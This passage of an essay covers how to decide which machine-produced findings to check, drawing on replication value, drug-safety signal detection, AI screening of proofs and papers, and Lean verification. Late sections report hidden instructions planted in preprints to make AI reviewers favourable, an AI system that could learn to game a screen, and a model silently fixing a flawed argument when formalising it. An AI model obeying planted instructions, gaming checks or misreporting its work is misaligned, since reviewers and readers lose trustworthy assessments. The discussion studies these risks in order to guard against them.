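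Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, propose ranking claims by *replication value*, the value of knowing whether a claim is true (V) multiplied by the current uncertainty about it (U). U runs from 0, when people are sure either way, to 1, when the claim is as likely to be true as false. Before anyone repeats the study, the claim is worth V(1 − U) to its users. A perfect replication would remove all the uncertainty and raise that worth to V, a gain of VU. The Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, scores close to zero despite its fame, because hundreds of psychology classes reproduce it every year.

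Replication value peaks when a claim is equally likely to be true or false. In Kuhle's model, a free and perfect check is worth the smaller of ρV and (1 − ρ)D. This peaks at a 50 percent chance that the claim is true when D equals V, but at 67 percent when D is twice V. Replication value can therefore rank a claim too low when most people believe it and an error would be very harmful. Isager and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller definition could account separately for the harm of being wrong.

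A team choosing which studies to repeat should compare the gain per dollar. If three studies have equal replication value, and the team can afford to repeat either the first one or both of the others, it should repeat the two. The quality of the repeat also matters, since repeating a badly designed study may leave people as uncertain as before.

To apply the idea to thousands of papers, somebody has to put numbers on value and uncertainty. Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, use citations per year for value and one divided by the square root of the number of participants for uncertainty:

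replication value = citations / (age in years + 1) × 1/√(participants)

An eight-year-old paper with 90 citations and 100 participants scores 10 × 1/10 = 1. With 25 participants, it would score 2. The formula is meant to produce a shortlist, which researchers read closely before picking a study.

The calculation is feasible on a fairly large scale. In *Exploring a formal approach to selecting studies for replication* (2023), Isager, Lakens and colleagues used it to rank 1,358 brain-imaging studies. They also tried to collect more statistical detail about each main finding but failed because they found it too difficult to identify which test supported it.

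It is much less clear whether the ranking picks out the right studies. In a first test, Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens compared 167 psychology studies that researchers had chosen to replicate with 4,071 others. The replicated studies had a median score of 1.01, against 0.22 for the rest. But this supports the formula only if researchers were already choosing well. The citation counts date from 2020, years after researchers had chosen the studies, and the team had to drop 11,033 of the original 15,104 comparison studies because of missing identifiers. The team calls the evidence preliminary.

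In *The is-ought problem in deciding what to replicate*, Kamermans, Dudda and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that researchers choose which studies to replicate by their value. They coded the stated motives behind 1,075 psychology replications, and only 5 percent mentioned the influence of the original study. Their coding is preliminary, and nearly half of the replications were by authors repeating their own work, usually within the same article. An earlier review by Isager found reasons related to value in 52 of the 68 replication reports that gave any justification. The results probably differ partly because the two reviews covered different kinds of replication.

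The formula did worse in a second test. *Thinking beyond RVCN* (Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij, 2025) compared the formula's scores with Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, and found almost no relationship (correlations of −0.09 and −0.12). In one of the two datasets, the eight studies that reviewers had recommended for replication after a qualitative assessment had a mean score of 0.48, while the other 49 averaged 1.38. In the other dataset, the recommended studies scored slightly higher than the rest, 0.61 against 0.53. Eight studies is a small sample, and the reviewers had considered only studies with ambiguous Bayes factors, so the result partly repeats the finding that the two measures are almost unrelated.

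In their reply to this and other commentaries, Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025) argue that the two methods measure different things. One study in the comparison had 303 citations and fewer than 20 participants in each condition. Its Bayes factor of 126 leaves little doubt that the effect exists, but the small sample leaves the effect's size very uncertain. Another had 213 participants, 123 citations and a Bayes factor of 0.97, so its data hardly favoured either hypothesis. The first study ranks higher for replication under the formula but lower under the Bayes factor. Their argument is a fair defence of the formula as one possible measure, but it doesn't show that the formula finds the studies where a replication would do the most good.

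Citation counts are a poor guide to the chance of error, which is the other half of expected loss. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that citations either rise with successful replication or are unrelated to it. Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens cite a 2021 study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy that suggests the opposite, that work that fails to replicate is cited more. Until this is settled, a team that reads the most-cited findings should justify its choice by the damage an error would do, without assuming that errors are more common there.

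People can also use scores like these in ways the designers did not intend. Feldman (2025), in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, reports that journal reviewers have already invoked replication value when judging his team's finished replications. A score meant to help people choose what to check could then make it harder to publish checks of low-scoring results.

### Stakes that nobody can foresee

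Choosing what to read by its stakes is difficult because people often don't know what the stakes are. A minor lemma that nobody notices this year may support fifty theorems in five years. People usually estimate the stakes by counting what already depends on a finding. Citations are one such count, but they are useless for new results. The replication formula gives every uncited paper a score of zero, so on 6 October it would have ranked all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts equally.

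Dependencies between the results themselves are available sooner, because a proof normally names the results it uses. A count of these dependencies should include indirect uses. If three theorems use a lemma and ten further results build on each of those theorems, an error in the lemma could affect 33 results, although only three use it directly. In OpenAI's release, such a count would have given higher priority to the paper with the sign error and to the two unconfirmed results that the proof on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on.

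These counts are accurate only if the references are, and references in First Proof's AI solutions were sometimes invented or missing. Counts can also be manipulated. Commentators on the replication formula point out that people can buy citations, and AI systems that write thousands of papers could cite one another at almost no cost.

Doctors, engineers and courts rely on findings without writing papers about them, so citation databases miss much of the use that matters. In their reply, Isager and colleagues welcome a proposal to count references in legal documents, and they accept that no single measure of value is correct. They would also include how central a finding is to a theory if someone found a practical way to measure it.

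No count can reliably predict which neglected result will become important. Bibliometricians call papers that attract attention only after many years "sleeping beauties", and Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens list them among the reasons past citations predict future ones imperfectly. A team can reduce the problem by recalculating the counts regularly and reading a lemma closely when its use begins to grow. The check comes too late for the first few users, who may have to repair or withdraw their work, but it protects everyone who would have built on the lemma afterwards. This works best when use grows slowly. If AI systems can build hundreds of results on a lemma in a week, the team has to recalculate much more often.

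### Recovering an honest error rate

Choosing what to read by its stakes distorts the estimated error rate, as any selective reading does. Isager and colleagues concede that their model, which selects studies by replication value, cannot be reconciled with the aim of the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. That project set out to estimate how often findings in leading psychology journals replicate, which requires a random sample.

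The conflict disappears if the team gives every finding a known chance of selection and makes that chance higher for high-stakes findings, as the earlier example did for long proofs. This chance is the finding's *inclusion probability*. The team counts each error it finds as one divided by that probability, so an error in a finding with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. Statisticians call the total the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published the method in 1952.

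Go back to the collection of 10,000 findings. The team reads all 100 high-stakes findings, which therefore have an inclusion probability of 1. It draws another 100 at random from the remaining 9,900, each of which has a probability of 100/9,900, or 1 in 99. Suppose the readers find five errors in the first group and two in the second. Each of the five counts once and each of the two counts 99 times, so the estimate is

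5 + 2 × 99 = 203 wrong findings,

or about 2 percent of the collection. Without the weights, the team would report seven errors in 200 readings, or 3.5 percent, which is far too high because high-stakes findings make up half of the readings but only 1 percent of the collection.

The weights correct for the results' unequal chances of being read. A wrong finding among the 9,900 has a 1-in-99 chance of entering the sample and counts as 99 if it does, so it adds exactly one to the estimated number of errors on average across possible samples. If the team misjudged the stakes, more of the harmful errors would go unread, but the estimated error rate would still be unbiased because the weights depend only on the chances the team actually used.

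The estimate is less precise than one from a uniform sample of the same size. All the uncertainty comes from the 100 random readings, and two errors in 100 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.2 to 7.0 percent among the 9,900. For the whole collection, the range is about 0.3 to 7.0 percent, compared with 0.6 to 5.0 percent for a uniform sample of 200 with four errors. But the team has read all 100 of the findings people rely on most, and it has caught all five errors there if its readers missed nothing.

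The team can also use more than two groups. It might give each of 900 moderately important findings a one-in-nine chance of being read, and count each error it discovers among them as nine. It should avoid very small chances, because a single error in a finding that had a one-in-a-thousand chance would add 1,000 to the estimate.

A team that reads only the 100 most important findings can't use this repair, because the other 9,900 had no chance of being selected. Adding 100 more that someone happened to notice would not help, because their chances of being selected are unknown.

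## The case for following surprising results, as drug regulators do

The examples of expected loss so far gave every finding in a group the same chance of error. Surprise is one way to distinguish findings within a group. Here, a claim is surprising if informed people would have thought it improbable before seeing the result.

Suppose a system reports 95 percent of the true claims it examines and 5 percent of the false ones. If it examines 1,000 claims that specialists think are as likely to be true as false, it reports 475 of the 500 true claims and 25 of the 500 false ones, so 5 percent of its reports are wrong. If it examines 2,000 claims that specialists think have only a 5 percent chance of being true, it reports 95 of the 100 true claims and 95 of the 1,900 false ones, so half of its reports are wrong. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but the second set contains far more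 false claims for it to mistake for true ones.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a reported claim is true equal the odds beforehand multiplied by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Even odds become 19 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become even.

Even with a better system, surprising claims are wrong more often. If the system reports 99 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones, the share of wrong reports falls to 1 percent for even-odds claims and 16 percent for surprising ones. A surprising report is then 16 times as likely to be wrong as an even-odds one, up from ten times. In psychology replication projects, the more surprising findings have also tended to hold up less often.

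The two rules from the previous section also favour reading surprising claims. Replication value peaks when a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a claim that had a 5 percent chance beforehand reaches that point once the first system reports it. In Kuhle's model, with the numbers used earlier, a reader should check such a claim but trust one that had even odds beforehand. But the reader should ignore a claim that had only a 1 percent chance beforehand, unless a correct result would be unusually valuable, because the claim is still 84 percent likely to be wrong after the first system reports it.

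### Most errors are unsurprising

The main objection to reading only surprising claims is that they are usually a small part of the output. If 100 of 10,000 findings are surprising in the sense above, 50 of them are wrong. Of the other 9,900, 5 percent, or 495, are wrong, so about 91 percent of the errors are in unsurprising findings.

Reading the 100 surprising findings first is still a good use of time, because it catches 50 errors, while a random sample of 100 would catch between five and six. The next 100 readings would catch only about five. Surprising claims would have to make up about 9 percent of the output to contain half of the errors. With the more accurate system, 86 percent of the errors would still be among the unsurprising findings.

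The objection weakens if people act more readily on surprising results. If an error in a surprising finding does ten times as much damage as an error elsewhere, the 50 surprising errors do about as much harm in total as the other 495. Whether surprising claims have that much influence varies by field, so a team would have to check.

### How regulators measure surprise

Drug regulators follow surprises on a large scale. Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators rely on *spontaneous reports*, in which a doctor, patient or company describes harm that they suspect a medicine caused. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects these in a database called EudraVigilance, which held 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025. It received almost 1.8 million reports that year (EMA, *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*, 2026). The World Health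 Organization's database, VigiBase, held about 42.4 million reports on the same date (Panajotovikj and Mestres, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, 2026).

Counting reports is not enough to find a side effect, since widely used drugs attract more reports of every kind. Nor can regulators calculate how often a drug causes harm, because people who take it without trouble don't file reports. They ask instead whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. This comparison is called *disproportionality analysis*, and it starts from a two-by-two table like this invented one:

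| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 249,500 | 250,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

(20/1,000) ÷ (500/250,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.002 = 10.

The *reporting odds ratio* uses odds in place of shares:

(20 × 249,500) ÷ (980 × 500) ≈ 10.2.

The two are close whenever the reaction is rare among reports.

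The *information component* compares the observed count with an expected one. Liver failure appears in 520 of the 251,000 reports, so if the drug and the reaction were unrelated, about 1,000 × 520/251,000 ≈ 2.07 of the drug's reports would mention it. Analysts add a half to both counts and take the logarithm to base 2:

log₂((20 + 0.5)/(2.07 + 0.5)) ≈ 3.

Each unit is a doubling, so a value of 3 means about eight times as many reports as expected. The added halves matter most when counts are tiny. If analysts expected 0.01 reports and received one, that is a hundred times the expected number, and the value would be 6.6 without the halves. With them it is about 1.6, and the lower end of its 95 percent interval is far below zero.

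Analysts flag a drug-reaction pair when these figures pass set thresholds. A widely used British rule requires a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how badly chance alone fits the table) of at least 4. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* uses the lower end of the 95 percent interval, which must be at least 1 for the reporting odds ratio, with at least three reports, and above 0 for the information component. The liver-failure example passes both tests easily, with a lower end of about 6.5 for the odds ratio and a little above 2 for the information component.

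This does not mean the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. The 1,000 in the table is a count of reports, not patients, and the drug may be prescribed mainly to people whose livers were already failing.

Some researchers try to make flags more reliable by requiring several measures to agree. *Generational safety profiles of BTK inhibitors*, which examines a class of cancer drugs, calculates four measures and accepts a flag only if more than one produces it. But all four use the same two-by-two table, so misleading reports are likely to skew them all in the same direction. A second database may also help less than it seems to. Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports that appear in both VigiBase and the main American database.

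### From a flag to a warning

Flagging a result only determines what people look at next. Drug regulators similarly reserve the word *signal* for information about a possible side effect that deserves further investigation.

At EMA, software turns the reports into regular monitoring tables for each active substance. In 2025 it produced 14,555 tables, covering 2,799 substances, for EMA and the national regulators to screen. EMA's own team looked in detail at 1,201 potential signals that year. About two-thirds of these came from screening the database, and most of the others came from scientific literature.

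The next step is *validation*, in which reviewers decide whether there is enough evidence to continue. They read the individual reports and ask whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it ended after the patient stopped taking it, and whether another medicine or illness could explain it. Of the 1,201 potential signals, EMA closed 894 without validating them, kept 99 under observation and was still working on 175 at the end of the year. Only 33, about 3 percent, went to its safety committee.

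The committee receives a signal after one of its members, or the country responsible for the substance, has confirmed it. It then sets priorities and assesses the evidence. In 2025 it assessed 60 signals, including 27 from national regulators. By the end of the year it had recommended new product information for 26, judged routine monitoring sufficient for 12, and sent one to a formal review of the medicine's benefits and risks. It was still working on the other 21. Reviewers had already discarded most of the flags by this stage, and two-thirds of the 39 signals with an outcome led to new product information.

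Some of these would have been hard to predict. The committee recommended that six cancer drugs carry a warning about skin reactions in tattoos, and that the antipsychotic clozapine carry one about appendicitis. The formal review followed reports of elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a chikungunya vaccine.

In a pilot that ran from February 2018 to 2025, drug companies monitored EudraVigilance for signals involving selected substances. EMA and the national regulators received 61 standalone notifications from companies, considered 13 valid and confirmed only one. The European Union has now dropped the requirement to send such notifications. Companies also report safety problems in other ways, so these figures are weak evidence of how many they notice.

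### Ranking the flags in Uppsala

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden screens VigiBase for the World Health Organization. Until 2014 it used the information component to decide what its staff should look at. It then switched to vigiRank, a model that combines disproportionality with four other features of the reports on a drug and a reaction: how many are recent, how many are nearly complete, how many include a written account of the case, and how many countries they come from.

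Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, work through an invented case with eight reports. Three are recent, three are nearly complete and three include a written account. The reports are disproportionate, and four countries show more of them than expected. The model starts from −3.45, and the five features together add 2.00, which gives −1.45. A standard formula turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

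1/(1 + e^1.45) ≈ 0.19.

The highest possible score is 0.34. If the reports are disproportionate but have none of the other features, the score is 0.023, about an eighth of the score in the example. The Uppsala centre therefore gives low priority to a pair that is surprising on the numbers alone.

Staff choose which drugs and reactions to cover, rank the drug-reaction pairs, and spend about two weeks working down the list. They set aside side effects that the product information already mentions, and a medical doctor checks each decision to investigate a pair further. Staff have to rank the pairs because there are so many. The list contained 24,251 pairs when the centre screened reports about children, according to *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*.

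Clinical experts then study the surviving pairs in depth. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, they read the cases together, search the literature and apply the Bradford Hill criteria, considerations for judging whether an association is causal. If the evidence is strong enough, the centre sends a signal to national regulators, who decide whether to change the product information, warn the public or withdraw the drug. Most signals later appear in a public newsletter.

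Caster and colleagues counted the outcomes at each stage of a May 2014 screen and compared them with the centre's earlier results for similar pairs.

| | vigiRank, 2014 | Disproportionality alone, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth assessments | 18 | 215 |
| Signals | 6 | 19 |

Staff needed about 32 initial assessments for each signal with vigiRank and about 84 without it. The improvement is statistically significant, but the vigiRank figure is based on only six signals from 194 assessments, which is compatible with a long-run rate of about 1 to 7 percent. The centre also reorganised its staff when it introduced the model. Caster and colleagues argue that the reorganisation would mainly have changed which pairs went to in-depth assessment, not what the experts concluded about them. Their argument is reasonable, though they also call for independent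 verification.

The scores are useful for ranking pairs but should not be read as probabilities. Staff assessed 194 pairs, each with a score of at least 0.061. If the scores were probabilities, we would expect at least 12 signals among those pairs, twice as many as the experts found.

### How well the statistics work

A common way to test these methods is to check whether they pick out side effects doctors already know about. *A prediction model‐based algorithm for computer‐assisted database screening of adverse drug reactions* did this with Dutch reports, using official product information as the list of known side effects. A model based on the number of reports and the reporting odds ratio ranked a known pair of drug and side effect above another pair 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A fuller model, which also used information such as who had filed the reports,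 did so 74 percent of the time. Among the fuller model's 800 highest-ranked pairs, 155 were possible new signals, compared with 98 for the simpler model.

So on this test, disproportionality carries some information about real side effects, but not very much. The test is imperfect, because a pair missing from the product information may be a side effect that nobody has recognised yet, and the test then counts a correct detection as an error. Doctors may also report a reaction because they have read about it in the product information, which makes known side effects easier to detect than new ones. Caster and colleagues prefer to test methods on signals as they stood before regulators had settled them.

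Under-reporting is the best-known weakness of spontaneous reports. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, typically, about 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported. If the same share went unreported for every drug and reaction, the ratios would not change, because both sides of the comparison would shrink by the same proportion. But a drug that had harmed 30 people would produce about two reports, too few to pass a three-report threshold.

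Under-reporting does more harm when it is uneven. In the liver-failure example, if doctors missed the link to this drug in nine of every ten cases they would normally report, the 20 reports would fall to two. The proportional reporting ratio would fall to about 1, and the drug would not stand out. Doctors are likely to miss the link when a side effect resembles a common illness. For example, people rarely suspect painkillers when a 75-year-old man has a heart attack.

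Conversely, publicity can make a drug look more dangerous than it is. Say that two of a drug's 1,000 reports are of liver failure, the usual share, when a newspaper links the drug to liver failure. Patients and doctors start to report cases they would not otherwise have reported, and the two reports become six. The proportional reporting ratio rises to 3 and passes the British rule. The reporting odds ratio also passes its threshold, while the information component narrowly misses its own. The drug is no more dangerous than before the article. Reviewers can sometimes spot this from the dates of the reports, but they can't tell from the ratio alone whether harm or attention has increased.

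A third failure, *masking*, comes from the comparison group. If the table also included a heavily reported drug with 20,000 reports, half of which mentioned liver failure, the comparison group would have 10,500 such reports among 270,000, or 3.9 percent. The first drug's rate would still be 2 percent, but its proportional reporting ratio would drop from 10 to about 0.5. Analysts can undo the effect by removing the second drug and recalculating, if they realise that it is responsible.

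Mass vaccination made this a practical concern. About 20 percent of the reports in VigiBase relate to vaccines, according to *VigiBase* (2026), and vaccine reports have their own typical reactions, such as fever and sore arms. EMA says its methods group completed an assessment of masking by COVID-19 reports under its 2022–2025 plan.

A hospital, a patient and a company can also each report the same case, and those three reports could be enough to meet a three-report threshold. In 2025, EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates.

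### Language models and case reports

Much of the useful evidence in a report is in its written account, which disproportionality statistics don't use. Language models could read these accounts and help reviewers decide which cases need a doctor's attention. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration introduced Elsa, an internal assistant built on a language model, and listed summarising adverse events among its uses. EMA's methods group has run pilots on automatic literature review and automatic case adjudication (using software to judge whether a medicine probably caused the reaction). It has also worked on a reference dataset of adverse reactions.

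EMA's account of its pilots gives no accuracy figures, so these projects show what regulators want to automate but not yet how well it works. A fair test would, like the one for vigiRank, count how many of the model's choices experts eventually confirmed as signals. Experts would also need to read some of the cases the model rejected, because a model could score well by choosing only obvious cases. Weaknesses in the reports could also limit the model, since it can't detect a reaction that nobody reported.

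### Finding the faulty part of a machine's output

The two-by-two table applies quite directly to errors in machine-produced findings. The "drug" is something the findings share, such as a lemma, dataset, piece of code or model version, and the "reaction" is an error that a reader has identified.

In the earlier example of 1,000 theorems, 30 of the 100 proofs that use the misread lemma are wrong. A random sample of 100 would typically contain ten proofs that use the lemma, three of them wrong, and 90 others with two wrong. The ratio is

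(3/10) ÷ (2/90) = 13.5.

This passes the British rule, though the information component is again slightly below its threshold because there are only three errors. The team now has a reason to examine the other 90 proofs that use the lemma.

The team has an advantage over a drug regulator because it can count how many findings use the lemma and how many of those its readers studied. If it draws the sample at random, 30 percent is an estimate of the error rate among proofs that use the lemma, and publicity and under-reporting don't distort it. If it relies instead on complaints from whoever happens to read the findings, it has the regulator's problems, because famous results will attract more complaints and obscure ones may attract none.

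A team looking for lemmas that are over-represented among a model's errors also has to expect false alarms. The model's proofs may draw on thousands of lemmas, and some will be over-represented by chance. The European Medicines Agency closes about three-quarters of the potential signals it reviews, and the team should be ready to close a similar share.

Something like masking can happen with proofs too. If the model makes the same mistake in a fifth of all its proofs, whatever lemma they use, every lemma has about the same error rate and every ratio is close to 1. Comparing the model's proofs only with each other cannot reveal the mistake, so the team would need an outside comparison, such as papers by people or proofs by an earlier model.

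### What to expect from a finding

People can also measure how surprising each finding is if they have something to compare it with, most obviously earlier literature. Cheetham and Seshadri used the literature this way when they compared the common symmetry types in GNoME's list with those of crystals that people had made. The share without a centre of symmetry was more than 30 times as large in GNoME's list. The two counts are not perfectly matched, but any drug regulator would notice a ratio that large.

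The literature is less helpful when a finding addresses a question nobody has studied before. It also contains errors, and a correct result that contradicts a mistaken consensus will look surprising. Surprising results deserve to be read, but readers should not assume that the machine made the error.

Forecasts can fill some of these gaps. Specialists would write down their probability for each outcome before seeing the machine's answer, since people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. For the 372 result families in OpenAI's October release, five forecasters spending five minutes on each would need about 155 hours in total, or 19 working days, while refereeing all the manuscripts would take roughly 1,100 expert days. OpenAI could have made such forecasts possible by publishing its list of 4,000 problems before it ran the model.

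For a claimed proof, the base-rate argument depends on the chance that the system can produce a correct proof, so forecasters have to estimate that rather than the chance that the conjecture is true. Most specialists may believe a conjecture and still be astonished that anyone has proved it. The best model in Adamczewski and Bloom's test solved 3 percent of the problems. If a model with that success rate reported 95 percent of its real successes and also claimed proofs for 5 percent of the problems it had failed to solve, about 63 percent of its claimed proofs would be wrong. Newer models may do much better, so forecasters would need the particular model's success rate on problems of similar difficulty.

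Other AI models could supply forecasts for far less money. A team might have several of them predict each result, then send people the results that differ from the predictions. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, because they may all make the same wrong prediction.

An error that agrees with the expected value doesn't arouse suspicion, whatever the source of that value. A false measurement looks like confirmation when it matches earlier ones, and a flawed proof of something everybody believes looks like progress. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Larry Guth's First Proof problem relied on an invented theorem, but its conclusion was true and would have surprised no specialist. The referees found the fault only because they were reading every solution, including those with unsurprising conclusions.

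## The case for letting language models screen first

The best reason to let a language model read first is that it can read every finding when there are 10,000 of them, and people can't. Random sampling leaves most findings unread, and people who choose by stakes or surprise have to judge a finding without examining its argument. A *machine screen* can examine the argument in every finding and direct people to those most likely to be wrong.

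### What a screen catches and what it leaves

Suppose 500 of 10,000 findings are wrong. A screen catches 90 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the rest, so it flags 450 wrong findings and 475 sound ones, 925 in all. The other 9,075 pass, and 50 of those are wrong. If people read only the flagged findings, the error rate among the unread ones is about 0.6 percent, down from 5 percent without the screen.

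People who study all 925 flagged findings will correct 450 errors if they miss none. If they studied 925 findings chosen at random, they would correct about 46. Studying 925 findings would still take about 1,400 expert days at First Proof's rate, but studying the whole collection would take more than 15,000.

The result is worse if the screen always misses one class of error. Suppose 100 of the errors belong to that class, and the screen catches 90 percent of the other 400. Then 140 wrong findings pass, and 100 of them share a single cause. The people who read the flagged findings can't notice this, because they never see an example of the missed class. About 43 percent of the findings they read are wrong, so the screen seems to work well.

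Whether people should read what a screen flags or what it passes depends on how much of the output is wrong. If most findings are sound, it makes sense to read the flagged ones, because they contain most of the errors. If a system is working on open problems and usually fails, it makes more sense to discard what the screen rejects and read the rest.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind took the second approach in December 2025 with Aletheia, a mathematical research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long run on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which checks solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose, rated 212 solutions as potentially correct.

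Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed the 212 results down to 27 candidates, which specialists then studied closely. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

The verifier cut the reading by 70 percent, but more than two-thirds of what it passed was wrong. If all 488 attempts it rejected were flawed, it stopped 488 of 625 flawed attempts, or 78 percent. If some of the 488 were sound, the share was smaller. The team did not have time to evaluate Aletheia's output on every problem, so the number of good solutions the verifier rejected is unknown.

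The 50 correct answers to the wrong question illustrate a blind spot shared by solver and verifier. Some problem statements were faulty, but more often Aletheia lacked information about the database's conventions and used a different, valid meaning of a technical term. The verifier presumably lacked it too, and a verifier that misreads a question the same way as the solver will approve the answer.

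Feng and colleagues spent longest finding out whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it. This took even longer than checking the proofs. At one point they counted nine new solutions that Aletheia had found by itself, but further searching reduced the count to five, three of which solved only part of a problem. The other eight of the 13 successes were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, partly for this reason and partly because the 700 include problems that were open only because nobody had noticed the answer.

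### AI reviewers and attempts to fool them

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence tried AI reviewing on a larger scale for its 2026 conference. Each of the roughly 23,000 papers that went to full review received one labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI gave no score or recommendation, and people still made every decision. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on technical accuracy. The survey is good evidence that the AI reviews were useful, but it can't show how many errors they missed.

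Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 percent of the errors, and only about 6 percent of the problems it reported were among those 91. Newer models probably do better, but a screen that performed like this one would miss most of the errors and raise mostly false alarms.

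AI reviewers' scores can also contradict their comments. In *BadScientist* (Jiang et al., 2025), one AI system fabricated unsound papers and others reviewed them. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. A team that uses such a reviewer should therefore act on its specific objections and ignore its overall score.

Authors can also try to manipulate the reviewer directly. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites an experiment at the 2024 NeurIPS conference in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could satisfy the assistant with invented justifications. An AI system that writes findings could learn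 to do something similar, without anyone intending it, if its developers train it to pass a particular screen.

Human reviewers don't set a very high standard either. *SE Journals in 2036* (Menzies, Avgeriou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at AI conferences in which independent review teams disagreed on half of the accepted papers. Screening can be worthwhile even if the model doesn't match a careful expert, because most findings would otherwise get no expert review.

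### A claim audit with 20 human checks

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined four AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results. Their automated audit checked whether a cited source supported the idea drawn from it, whether the code that ran implemented the method described, and whether the experiments justified the conclusion. It labelled each link as supported, mismatched or unverifiable.

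The audit could not verify 198 of 706 records. A language model with web access then looked for more evidence on them. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and could not settle the other 28. Most of the unverified claims were sound, but about 18 percent were not, and accepting them all by default would have let those errors through.

People reviewed 20 records and kept 14 of the automated labels. Encouragingly, all six changes were in the claim's favour. Reviewers changed five labels from unverifiable to supported after recovering files from the original runs, and the sixth, an apparent mismatch, turned out to be a misreading of how much a citation was meant to support.

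However, the 20 records were not a random sample, so 70 percent is not an estimate of the audit's accuracy. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 20 would be compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. The reviewers could also consult evidence the automated audit did not have, so some of the changes reflect better records rather than better judgement.

Record-keeping greatly affected how much the audit could verify. Wang and colleagues built one of the four systems and designed it to keep its sources, code versions and test results. In the first audit, 7 percent of that system's records could not be verified, compared with 42 to 59 percent for the other three. The comparison favours their own system and covers only three research tasks, but it suggests that a producer can make screening much easier by saving the evidence as it works.

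### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean is the strictest screen mathematicians have. If it accepts a proof with no added axioms and no steps marked as missing, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms. Hidden instructions and confident prose don't affect the check.

The model that produced a proof can safely translate it into a formal language, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. OpenAI did this in August 2026 when it released solutions to ten open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a single model found the arguments, helped people write them up and then translated each one into Lean. Lean would have rejected any formal proof in which the model had made a mistake.

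According to the repository for OpenAI's October release, 42 percent of the results had Lean proofs, though some press reports say that 42 percent lacked them. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites the repository for this figure and for a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says about half of the results were unverified at release, which is roughly consistent with the remaining 58 percent.

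A Lean proof is only as useful as its formal statement. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how a translation can change a claim without causing an error in Lean. Suppose a text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and then sets r = 1/(n + 1). A solution always exists, since x = n and y = 0 works, so neither n nor r exists. But a standard Lean function returns 0 as the smallest member of an empty set. A translation that uses this function makes r equal to 1, and Lean then accepts the claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though the r in the original text does not exist.

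The same authors prove that no program can detect every undefined object of this kind, even with a device that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any program will eventually stop). This worst-case result rules out a translator that is always faithful, but we can infer little from it about how often translators fail on ordinary papers.

Lean can also accept a proof of the right theorem when the written proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues asked a version of GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof compiled might conclude that the written argument was sound.

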